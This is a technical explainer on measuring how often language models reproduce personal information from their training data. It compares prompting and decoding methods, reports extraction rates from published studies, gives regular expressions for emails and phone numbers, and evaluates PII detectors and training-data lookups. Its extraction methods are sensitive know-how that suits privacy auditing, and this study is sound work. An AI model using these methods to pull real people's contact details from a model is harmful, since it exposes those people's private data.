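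Newer models can reproduce a lot of training text without a prompt. Barmina and colleagues found that 41% of OLMo 3 32B's unprompted outputs contained at least 50 tokens in a row from its training data, compared with about 9% when they gave it the first 50 tokens of training documents. But 72 of the 100 matching unprompted outputs they inspected were coding exercises or other code, so a high rate of copying from an empty prompt is weak evidence of how often a model repeats contact details.

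True prefixes test discoverable memorization, and they find partly different text from random snippets. Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods on a set of training passages for GPT-J. True prefixes recovered 5,010 of the passages. Random snippets recovered 1,799 of those, or 36%, plus 618 that the true prefixes had missed. Recovering that many with random snippets took several hundred billion tokens of output, so a run of 25,000 random snippets would find much less of the memorized text.

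### Requests from ordinary users

Few users type any of these prompts. A more natural test is to ask for personal information. Luo and colleagues gave their models requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses" in 32 languages. For each language, they generated 20,000 continuations for email addresses and 20,000 for phone numbers. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Many outputs were generic, such as addresses starting with "info@" or "service@".

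Prompts can also ask about a particular person by name. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) describes ten prompts that ask for someone's birthday, email address or home address. Llama 3.2 always returned a precise birthday, and more than half the time it returned a consistent email address and a consistent home address. Consistency alone is weak evidence of memorization, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

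Most real requests don't involve contact details. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chat models 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as tutorials, letters and film reviews. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in a large collection of web pages. They found similar rates in more than 70,000 real conversations from two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

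The rate depended heavily on the task. It averaged 27% for requests for encyclopedia articles, and it was at least three times as high for explanatory writing in general as for creative writing. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a copied string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

More recently, Barmina and colleagues checked outputs against the models' actual training data. When they used everyday sentences as prompts, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a 50-token passage copied from that data, compared with 9% to 14% for true prefixes. However, they used base models, and they describe their prompts as controlled inputs rather than a sample of what users type.

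Both studies measure copied text in general and count only matches above a minimum length, so they would miss most email addresses in otherwise new text. Ordinary requests could elicit personal information at a much lower rate than these figures or, for some kinds of request, a higher one.

To measure how often models repeat personal information in real conversations, researchers could replace Common Crawl with a sample of such conversations in step 1, use whole user messages instead of ten-token snippets, and search the answers for contact details. They would have to be especially careful to exclude details copied from the user's message, because people often paste emails, signatures and CVs into a chat and ask the model to rewrite them.

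## Choosing how the model generates text

After fixing the prompts, evaluators choose a decoding method, the rule the software uses to pick each token. With the same model and prompt, an address can appear in a third of the outputs under one rule and in none under another.

### What each method does to the probabilities

The probability of a continuation is still the product of its tokens' probabilities, but the decoding method adjusts each token's probability first. Below, $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$ at some point in the text, and $q(v)$ is the adjusted probability. The common methods work as follows.

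- **Greedy decoding** sets $q$ to 1 for the most probable token and to 0 for all others.
- **Temperature sampling** uses $q(v)=p(v)^{1/T}/\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}$. A temperature $T$ of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favors the likely tokens, and one close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding.
- **Top-k sampling** keeps the set $K$ of the $k$ most probable tokens and uses $q(v)=p(v)/\sum_{u\in K}p(u)$ for those, and 0 for the rest.
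- **Top-p sampling** does the same, but $K$ is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. It keeps many tokens where the model is unsure and often only one where the model is nearly certain.

Suppose a model gives the first token of a memorized address a probability of 0.4 and a rival token 0.6. Once the first token is in place, the rest of the address follows with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the rival every time, so it never writes the address here, however often the researcher repeats the prompt. One sample from the model's own probabilities contains the address with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and at least one of ten samples contains it with probability

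$$1-(1-0.36)^{10}=98.8\%.$$

Suppose the first token of an address in the training data has a probability of 0.40, and the first token of a different continuation has the remaining 0.60. Top-k sampling with k = 40 keeps both tokens. Top-p sampling keeps both at a threshold of 0.9 but drops the address's token at 0.5, because the other token alone exceeds that threshold. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of the address's token from 0.40 to 0.31, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.45.

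A high temperature is still a poor way to find memorized addresses, because it also lowers the probability of tokens that were almost certain. Suppose the next token of an address has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the correct token's probability falls to 9%. Limiting sampling to the 40 most likely tokens (k = 40) at the same temperature raises it to 96%.

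A different drawback of top-k sampling is that it gives zero probability to any string that needs a token from outside the top k. If the first token of an address ranks 41st with a probability of 0.002, and the rest then follows almost certainly, sampling from all tokens produces the address about once in 500 attempts. Top-k sampling with k = 40 never produces it from that position, though it may still do so after other text, if the first token then ranks in the top 40.

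### Calculating the probability without sampling

Hayes and colleagues use these probabilities to replace the yes-or-no test for discoverable memorization. They call a string $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts with its own prefix produce it at least once with a probability of at least $p$. If $p_z$ is the probability of producing the string in one attempt, the formula for repeated attempts gives the number needed:

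$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

For the address above, with $p_z=0.36$, six attempts are enough for a 90% chance and eleven for a 99% chance.

Researchers can calculate $p_z$ for a known string without generating anything. Generation is slow because the model has to run again after each new token, but it can process a known string and its prefix in a single forward pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. The software then applies the decoding rule at each position and multiplies the resulting probabilities, or adds their logarithms, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* describes. To test this method, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

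They then applied the method to 10,000 excerpts from the Enron emails, using 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the target. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the targets, while top-k sampling (k = 40) reproduced more as the number of attempts increased, up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. They also tested phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile. Greedy decoding missed some of these too, and the gap was wider for numbers with more repetitions.

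Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk, because someone who samples only a few times may extract less than greedy decoding does. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling took more than 17 attempts per excerpt to match the number of targets that greedy decoding reproduced in one attempt, counting a target if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing. When only targets with at least a 99.9% chance counted, it took more than 169.

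Melis and colleagues found the same pattern with Pythia 12B and their own selection of 10,000 Enron emails. The greedy output contained the target for 4.9% of prefixes, and a single top-k sample contained it for 2.0%. But 6.8% of the targets had a probability above 1% under top-k sampling, so repeated sampling would eventually find more targets than greedy decoding does. Their greedy rate is well above the 3.07% that Hayes and colleagues got with the same model. Melis and colleagues warn that results are sensitive to how the emails are filtered and sampled, so it is safer to compare decoding methods within a study than between studies.

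The decoding method can change which of two models appears to repeat its training data more often. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but a lower rate under top-k sampling for every number of attempts they compared.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce a string by chance. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that they treated as unseen text. For Pythia 2.8B, almost none of these targets had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of them had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron targets.

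Researchers often count a 50-token string as extractable if the model generates it with a probability of at least 0.001, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. Tests on text outside the training data support this threshold for 50-token strings, but not for email addresses. A ten-token address reaches 0.001 with a geometric mean of only 50% per token, which a model might achieve by guessing from a company's address format. A threshold for addresses therefore needs its own test on addresses that were not in the training data.

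The shortcut also cannot replace sampling in a run with random web prompts. A single pass gives the probability that an address comes directly after the prompt, but the address could appear anywhere in the next 256 tokens, after any other generated text. The shortcut is more useful once a sampled output contains a verified address, because the researcher can then calculate how probable the address was at that point in the output.

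Diffusion language models need a different calculation because they start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in an order that can vary. The probability of a string depends on that order, so in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) averaged it over repeated trials. They found that filling in fewer tokens per step generally makes exact copying more likely, so a study of such a model should report the number of steps as well as the temperature.

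### Copies with small changes

A model can also copy a passage while changing a comma or a space, and the calculation for one exact string misses this. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

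With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced, which is too many to check one by one. Sampling is possible but takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 needs about 100,000 samples per passage.

Their solution is a form of beam search, a method that extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable ones after each token. They keep 20, consider only tokens that top-k sampling would allow, and record each continuation's exact probability under top-k sampling. They then add up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of generating a close copy, because the search may have dropped other close copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

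The test of OLMo 2 32B used 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the model's training data. In the second row of the table, a passage counts if its probability is at least 0.001.

| Method | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training stayed close to zero.

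In the same work, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable from Llama 2 70B only when small changes were allowed. Top-k sampling gave the exact text of 1,289 of these passages a probability of zero. Some of the changes were as small as a space next to a dash.

For personal information, the tolerance should not extend to the address itself, because an address with one wrong letter belongs to someone else or to nobody. It can extend to the surrounding words, since a copied signature with a slightly different job title and the correct phone number still exposes the person. The same kind of search could add up the probabilities of continuations that contain an exact address. This would probably work well after a true prefix, but continuations of a random web snippet vary so much that 20 of them would cover very little of the total probability.

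### Greedy decoding and top-k sampling on the same prompts

Borkar and colleagues ran the same 25,000 random web prompts through each fine-tuned model twice, once with greedy decoding and once with top-k sampling at k = 40. The table gives the number of distinct addresses they extracted from versions of GPT-2 XL trained on the full set of addresses. Besides the Wikipedia articles, they used congressional hearings from the Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts.

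| Training text | Passes over the text | Top-k | Greedy | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia articles | 1 | 91 | 11 | 8.3 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2 | 136 | 19 | 7.2 |
| Wikipedia articles | 3 | 283 | 24 | 11.8 |
| Congressional hearings | 1 | 6,518 | 1,186 | 5.5 |
| Congressional hearings | 2 | 8,527 | 1,971 | 4.3 |
| Congressional hearings | 3 | 9,648 | 2,753 | 3.5 |

Across the ten models trained on increasing numbers of addresses, top-k sampling found 1.7 to 13.5 times as many addresses as greedy decoding after three passes over the Wikipedia text.

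The paper's appendix gives a far larger figure, putting extraction with top-k sampling at "over 800 times" that with greedy decoding, and a chart of the ratio has an axis that runs to 800. This is impossible for the Wikipedia series, where top-k sampling found at most 283 addresses. The ratio could not exceed 283 even if greedy decoding had found only one address, and it found 24.

The axis probably shows percentages. After one pass, the counts of 91 and 11 give a ratio of 827%, or about 8.3 times. The adjacent chart shows extraction rates on an axis labeled up to 0.36%, and 91 is 0.36% of 25,000 prompts. If both charts show the models after one pass, the figures are consistent, and "800 times" should read "8 times".

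An eightfold difference is still large, given that both methods produced one output per prompt. The likely reason is that an address is seldom the most probable continuation of unrelated text. Suppose top-k sampling has a 0.01% chance of choosing the first token of an address at each of the 256 positions in an output, and the rest of the address always follows. Sampling would then write an address in about 2.5% of outputs, while greedy decoding would never write one.

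Greedy decoding also tends to repeat the same text. Borkar and colleagues print a greedy output in which the model writes an address from the training data and then repeats the same fragment of a phone number over and over. Once this happens, the rest of the output has almost no chance of containing a new address. Top-k outputs are more varied, but they also contain more addresses, including invented ones, so there are more matches to verify.

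### Beam search after a true prefix

A study of GPT-J, *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. The researchers gave the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that came before each of 3,333 Enron addresses in its training data and checked whether the address appeared in the next 100 tokens it generated.

| Length of prefix | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
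|---|---:|---:|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 346 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 476 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 515 |

One study found no significant difference between decoding methods. It also tested short prompts that gave only the person's name as identifying information, such as "the email address of" followed by the name. The most successful template produced 68 addresses with greedy decoding and 73 with beam search.

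The two results are compatible because beam search, unlike random sampling, looks for highly probable text and gives the same output each time, as greedy decoding does. It can find an address even when the address's first token is slightly less probable than another. In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, a search that keeps two continuations would keep the address and eventually choose it, unless some continuation of the more probable first token had a total probability above 0.36. The GPT-J counts suggest that such small differences at the first token rarely determine whether the model produces an address after a true prefix.

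The prompts also differ. After a true prefix, a memorized address is often the most probable continuation, in which case greedy decoding finds it and random sampling can only miss it. This is why a single top-k sample did worse than greedy decoding in the tests by Melis and colleagues. After a random web snippet, the most probable text usually contains no address, and sampling gives the model a chance to generate something else.

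### Output length, samples per prompt and seeds

The right output length depends on the prompts. A few dozen tokens are enough after a true prefix, because the address should come immediately. With a random snippet, the model may need to write a sentence or a page before an address fits, and 256 tokens is a common choice. Extra length helps less with greedy outputs that have started to loop.

A fixed length also cuts off some addresses. A ten-token address will be incomplete if it starts in the last nine of 256 positions, or about 3.5% of them. The fragment may look like a complete address, as when the output stops after "jane@example.co". Researchers can avoid this by generating 30 extra tokens and counting only addresses that start within the first 256. Some outputs also end early because the model produces its end-of-text marker, so reporting the actual number of generated tokens is useful.

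Greedy decoding needs only one output per prompt. With sampling, a total of 25,000 outputs could consist of one sample from each of 25,000 prompts or ten from each of 2,500. One sample per prompt gives a more precise estimate of the share of outputs that contain an address, because samples from the same prompt resemble each other and add less information. Ten samples per prompt are better for learning how much the results vary for a given prompt, or for imitating a user who presses the "regenerate" button.

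A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator. Saving it lets someone else repeat a sampled run with the same software and hardware. If the generator is reset to the same seed before each sample of the same prompt, all ten samples will be identical. Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much the count varies by chance, and this variation can be used to calculate a confidence interval over seeds.

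Borkar and colleagues ran their experiments five times with different randomness in the training, so the variation between their models includes differences in what each one memorized. Changing only the sampling seed would vary the outputs but leave the model the same.

### Which method to use

Greedy decoding is the easiest method to repeat. It needs no seed, and differences between two models cannot come from random sampling. It suits a quick test that a developer runs on every new version of a model. It does not guarantee identical outputs, however. Borkar and colleagues point out that calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly between runs, which is enough to change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely.

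Sampling is closer to how people use models. Borkar and colleagues note that several commercial services, including those for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, offer text generation that combines top-k and top-p settings. To estimate how often users of a product see someone's details, researchers should therefore sample with that product's settings. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1 is better for comparison with earlier research, since many studies of open models use it.

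Generating one greedy output takes about as much compute as generating one sample of the same length. Using both methods on 25,000 prompts therefore doubles the number of generated tokens from 6.4 million to 12.8 million, whereas ten samples per prompt would require 64 million. For a list of known addresses with their true prefixes, calculating $p_z$ takes less compute than any of these and gives more information, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

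## Finding personal information with regular expressions

Researchers search the model's outputs with regular expressions. The simple email pattern shown earlier, `[a-z.]+@[a-z]+\.com`, misses or cuts short any address with a digit, a hyphen or an ending like ".org". Better patterns are longer but have the same kinds of parts.

### Building two patterns

A workable pattern for email addresses has four pieces:

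- `[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+` matches the username, which can contain letters, digits and a few symbols.
- `@` matches itself.
- `(?:[A-Za-z0-9-]+\.)+` matches one or more parts of the domain, each with a dot after it, such as "mail.example." The parentheses group these characters so that the last plus sign applies to all of them.
- `[A-Za-z]{2,}` matches the ending, such as "org", which must have at least two letters.

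Together they make:

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@(?:[A-Za-z0-9-]+\.)+[A-Za-z]{2,}`

A North American phone number has a three-digit area code, a three-digit central office code and four more digits. People separate these groups in different ways, so the pattern needs several optional characters:

- `(?<!\d)` rules out a digit directly before the number. `\d` stands for any digit.
- `(?:\+?1[-. ]?)?` allows the country code, 1 or +1. A question mark makes whatever comes before it optional.
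- `\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]?` matches the area code, with or without parentheses, and an optional hyphen, dot or space.
- `\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}` matches the other seven digits.
- `(?!\d)` rules out a digit directly after the number.

The full pattern is:

`(?<!\d)(?:\+?1[-. ]?)?\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]?\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}(?!\d)`

The table shows what the two patterns do with six invented strings.

| String | Match | Result |
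|---|---|---|
| Write to jane_doe7@mail.example.org. | jane_doe7@mail.example.org | Hit |
| sam AT example DOT com | None | Miss |
| logo@2x.png | logo@2x.png | False alarm: an image file |
| Call (212) 555-0147 | (212) 555-0147 | Hit |
| Part no. 4155550123 | 4155550123 | False alarm: a part number |
| int max = 2147483647 | 2147483647 | False alarm: the largest 32-bit signed integer |

Another pattern could catch "sam AT example DOT com". But people also write "sam at example.com", and a pattern that accepts this form will also match "look at example.com".

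### Rules that remove false alarms

Two published sets of patterns add rules to deal with such errors. The first comes from *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD), which searched ten large text collections for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network). Its patterns wrongly matched the software version "ui@0.7.3" as an email address, the version number 10.0.0.163 as an IP address, and the first ten digits of a longer property reference as a phone number. To reduce these errors, WIMBD discarded phone and IP matches with "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" within 50 characters.

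Subramani and colleagues built on these patterns to make a second set, which they call "regexes and rules", or R&R. They added a pattern for phone numbers with the +1 country code and one for IPv6 addresses, the newer and longer kind of IP address. They also added several rules:

- **Valid codes.** The area code and central office code of a phone number must be valid.
- **Nearby words.** None of 22 strings, such as "isbn", "patent", "serial" and "ticket", may appear in the 20 characters before a phone number or IP address.
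- **Surrounding text.** At least 10% of the 50 characters before the match must be letters, which removes long runs of numbers.
- **Placeholders.** The software discards 1234567890, the first ten digits of pi and a few other well-known numbers.

The first rule removes all timestamps that record time as the number of seconds since 1970, as many computers do. For dates from September 2001 to May 2033, these timestamps have ten digits and start with 1, and no North American area code starts with 1. The rule works less well on other numbers. Neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1, but 64% of random ten-digit numbers meet that condition, and many of those also have an area code that is in use.

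Both false phone numbers in the table pass this test, since 415 is a San Francisco area code and 214 is a Dallas one. The placeholder list includes 2147483647, though elsewhere the paper gives it as an example of a false alarm that still needs a rule. The part number would get through because the printed list of nearby words does not include "part", even though the paper describes a check for part numbers.

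These rules can also remove real phone numbers. "Ticket office: (212) 555-0147" contains a forbidden word, and "Suite #12, (212) 555-0147" contains a forbidden symbol.

Any borrowed pattern is worth testing on a few known strings before use. As printed, the R&R email pattern allows an underscore only after the first dot in the username, so it would return doe7@mail.example.org from the first string in the table. That address would fail a later check against the training data, or match a different person's address.

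### How accurate the patterns are

Subramani and colleagues compared the two sets of patterns by running both on the whole of the Pile and checking 1,750 matches by hand, 250 for each type of information in each set. They spread the sample over five kinds of text: academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous. R&R had higher precision in 17 of 20 comparisons (four types of information in five kinds of text). Five of those comparisons were for phone numbers with +1, which the WIMBD pattern cannot match. R&R's lead was statistically significant for email addresses and both kinds of phone number, but not for IP addresses.

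The paper also estimates how many of R&R's matches in the whole Pile were real. Dividing this estimate by the number of matches gives the precision. The last column shows the number of correct matches in the paper's sample, calculated from percentages reported for a later experiment.

| Type | Matches in the Pile | Estimated real | Precision | Correct out of 250 checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
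| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% | 214 (86%) |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% | 127 (51%) |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% | 61 (24%) |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% | 81 (32%) |

The two percentages in each row probably differ because the matches are spread unevenly across the five kinds of text, so a correct estimate has to weight some parts of the sample more than others. By either percentage, more than three in four of the ordinary phone matches were wrong, even with all the added rules.

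This audit measured precision but not recall. The researchers checked only strings that at least one detector had found, so they could not see what both detectors had missed. To measure recall, they would have had to read whole documents, which would have taken a large team and exposed people's personal information to everyone on it.

The lack of a recall figure matters most for phone numbers. WIMBD's own audit put the precision of its phone pattern on the Pile at 65%, and WIMBD used this to estimate that the Pile contains 38 million phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues put the same pattern's precision at nearly zero, and their R&R figures imply only about 0.3 million phone numbers. WIMBD's audit may have accepted too many wrong matches, or R&R's rules may discard many real numbers, and precision figures for R&R cannot show which.

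Precision also depends heavily on the kind of text. WIMBD checked up to 100 matches per type of personal information in each collection. In RedPajama, a general training set, 94% of the phone pattern's matches were correct, compared with 9% in computer code and 7% in image captions. Model outputs are also a different kind of text. They may contain less code than the Pile, or more repeated numbers, so researchers need to measure precision on the outputs they are studying.

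### Checking a sample by hand

Researchers can check the precision of a detector on their own outputs as follows:

1. **List the matches**, with about 100 characters of text on either side of each one.
2. **Remove repeats within an output.** A model stuck in a loop can write the same number fifty times, and these copies would dominate the sample.
3. **Write down what counts as correct.** Decide in advance how to treat placeholders, business addresses and addresses cut off by the end of the output.
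4. **Draw a random sample for each type**, such as 200 email addresses and 200 phone numbers. If there are fewer, check them all.
5. **Have two people label the sample separately**, then discuss the cases where they disagree.

An invented email address should count as a correct detection if the text uses it as an email address. The detector only needs to find strings of the right kind, not determine whether they came from the training data.

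If 180 of 200 matches are correct, the precision is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. When the sample takes a fixed number of matches from each of several kinds of output, the result needs weights. If kind $s$ has $D_s$ of the $D$ matches, and $c_s$ of the $m_s$ checked matches are correct, then

$$\text{precision}=\sum_s \frac{D_s}{D}\cdot\frac{c_s}{m_s}.$$

Labelers will see real personal details, so the labeling should stay within the research team. A language model can do some of it, but its reliability varies. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a language model reviewed disagreements between OpenAI's detector and the test set's labels. Where the detector had found something that the labels lacked, human reviewers checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them.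 Where the detector had missed a label, they agreed only 85% of the time.

### Other countries and information without a fixed format

Both published sets cover only North American phone numbers. They miss +44 20 7946 0958, a number in the London format, because its digits come in different groups. This pattern finds many international numbers:

`\+\d{1,3}(?:[-. ]?\d{2,4}){2,5}(?!\d)`

But the phone number pattern relies on the plus sign, and British web pages often give the same number as 020 7946 0958. A separate pattern for each country works better, though each new pattern adds false alarms. Email addresses are much more uniform, but the email pattern above still misses those written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

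Names have no fixed format. Two capitalized words can be a person, a street or a company, and "Rose" can be a flower. Most statements about someone's health, religion or family have no fixed format either. For example, "Her brother was diagnosed with asthma" reveals a medical condition and a family relationship but contains no number or symbol to search for. A pattern can find dates but can't distinguish dates of birth from other dates.

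A count based on regular expressions therefore leaves out some of the most sensitive information, however good the patterns are.

### Detectors that use context

A named-entity recognizer is a model trained to mark the names of people, places and organizations in text. Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool, combines a named-entity recognizer with regular expressions and other rules. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) compared Presidio with regular expressions on C4, checking 200 matches by hand for each type of personal information and method.

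| Type | Precision, Presidio | Precision, regular expressions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 99% | 74.5% |
| Phone numbers | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| International bank account numbers | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| IP addresses | 26% | 38.5% |
| Names | 52% | Not tested |

Presidio did so well on bank account numbers because it used their check digits, which the regular expression ignored. Its poor result on IP addresses came partly from labeling single colons as addresses. The gap on email addresses may be exaggerated, since WIMBD's pattern reached 99% on the same collection.

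Presidio does much worse on some other text. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), its recall was 75% but its precision was 25%, because it mistook numbers in math problems for personal information. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several test sets, reports a precision of 15% and a recall of 13% for Presidio. PIIBench counts a detection as correct only if the type and boundaries match exactly, which may explain part of the difference from the results on C4.

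Newer detectors are small language models that label all the words of a text at once instead of generating text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has eight broad categories, including names, addresses and phone numbers. With GLiNER models, users type in the categories they want. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared these with a detector they built at Cisco, which covers 12 types of personal information. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall on AI4Privacy, a set of artificial examples.

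| Detector | Recall, email addresses | Recall, phone numbers | Texts per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco's detector | 99.9% | 90.4% | 60 |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 98.3% | 80.8% | 13 |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | 98.2% | 93.5% | 31 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 99.0% | 94.8% | 6 |

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% matters when personal information is rare. In 25,000 outputs, it would produce about 25 false alarms for each type of personal information, compared with the 60 outputs that contained a real address in the earlier hypothetical run.

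Recall also depends on how the test set is labeled. On another set, NVIDIA's detector found 99.5% of IP addresses under the original labels, but only 72.1% after Hsu and Berlin relabeled the data to include IP addresses inside web links. Recall can differ between languages too. Among the credit card, tax and Social Security numbers that both sets of labels included, Cisco's detector found all of those in English but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

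A detector that relies on context can miss numbers that a model writes with no explanation. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when there was no phrase. It found at least 96% of email addresses in all three cases. De Bourcy and colleagues also tested disguised addresses written like "sam AT example DOT com". Privacy Filter found 98% of them, but its precision on these texts was only 56%.

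Privacy Filter is also meant to ignore business phone numbers and placeholders. This makes it useful for measuring harm to individuals, but its counts can't be compared with those from a regular expression that matches every phone number.

Results for names and addresses vary widely between tests. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. Across five English test sets, F1 was between 0.39 and 0.80 for names and between 0.30 and 0.85 for postal addresses. For names in Ukrainian and Farsi, it was below 0.04. De Bourcy and colleagues found F1 scores of about 0.9 for Russian and Arabic, which use the same scripts as Ukrainian and Farsi. But their test used artificial personal details, while Uppala's used general text about named people, many of whom a detector of private information may be right to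 ignore.

Large general-purpose language models cover the most types of personal information, because a prompt can describe any type. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal et al., 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of information. The table shows recall for the most sensitive types, such as health, religion, criminal offenses and dates of birth, and F1 for all types together.

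| Detector | Recall, most sensitive types | F1, all types |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presidio | 7% | 0.20 |
| GLiNER | 42% | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 0.64 |

The two general-purpose models are no longer the latest, so current ones may do better. But artificial records often state personal details more plainly than real text does ("Religion: Catholic"), which probably makes all these detectors look better than they would on a model's outputs. None of these comparisons includes Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a paid cloud service, so they give no error rate for it.

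The extra running time of these detectors matters much less for outputs than for training data. At the speeds Hsu and Berlin measured, Privacy Filter would take a little over an hour to search 25,000 outputs on one graphics processor, and Cisco's detector would take about seven minutes. Searching the 211 million documents in the Pile would take Privacy Filter about 400 days and Cisco's detector about 41 days, if each document took as long as one of the test texts. Regular expressions are therefore the usual choice for training data.

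A run of 25,000 outputs is small enough for researchers to use both methods. Regular expressions can count email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in a way that others can easily repeat. A detector that uses context can then find disguised addresses, names and health details, which researchers should report separately because they are harder to check against the training data. If the detector is a language model, running it on the researchers' own computers is safer, since sending the outputs to an outside company would disclose the personal details again.

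## Checking that a match comes from the training data

A regular expression matches invented addresses as readily as real ones. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with targeted sentences, only 27 of the 1,632 email-like strings and 15 of the 939 strings formatted like phone numbers were on their Enron list. An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, with the same model and prompts, had reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers without this check. The email counts of 245 and 1,632 are not directly comparable, because the two studies generated and searched the text somewhat differently, and neither measures how many addresses the model repeated. The checked counts are minimums, because the list covers only the Enron emails.

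Counting matches without checking them can also rank models in the wrong order. This table gives the averages per run for three models prompted with blank email headers.

| Model | Email-like strings | On the Enron list | Share on the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 70M | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6,382 | 263 | 4.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 4,963 | 374 | 7.5% |

Pythia 1.4B wrote more email-like strings than GPT-J but fewer addresses from the list. The share of email-like strings that are on the list varies so much between models that researchers can't measure it for one model and apply it to another.

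### Looking up a value

The same phone number can appear in several formats, so the first step is to put every value into a standard form. Makhlouf and colleagues ignore case in email addresses and compare phone numbers by their ten digits, so "(212) 555-0147" and "+1 212.555.0147" count as the same number. Deleting everything except digits from the training text can create false matches, because "Room 212, 555-0147" would also turn into that number. It is safer to find the phone numbers in the training text first and then standardize each one.

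The fastest way to check a match is to look it up in a list made in advance. Researchers run their detector over the training data once, standardize what it finds and store the results in a hash table, which takes about the same time to search however large it gets. But any address the detector misses in the training data will be missing from the table.

A list also has to match the data the model was trained on. The Pile contains a processed version of the Enron archive, and the processing removed some of the addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore kept only values they found in both the original archive and the Pile.

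The alternative is to search the training text itself, usually with a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "jane.doe@example.com" begins are next to each other in the list, so software can find them by repeatedly halving the range, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. In a trillion characters, this takes about 40 steps. But the array is about five times as large as the text, because each position needs about five bytes.

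For a single batch of outputs, building an index may not be worthwhile, because an Aho–Corasick automaton can search for many strings in one pass through the text. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, used one to search 378,035 clinical notes for passages that a model trained on those notes had copied. The search showed whether a passage appeared in one patient's notes or in many. They also sorted the copied text by content and found that when they prompted the model with a patient's appointment details, 36% of the tokens it copied from that patient's notes were template text, such as section headings and standard phrases. Similarly, a verified email address may be a company's "info@" address rather than a personal one.

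Both kinds of search also find a string inside a longer one. A search for ann@example.com will find joann@example.com, and a search for ten digits will find them inside a longer serial number. The software therefore has to check the characters on either side of each match.

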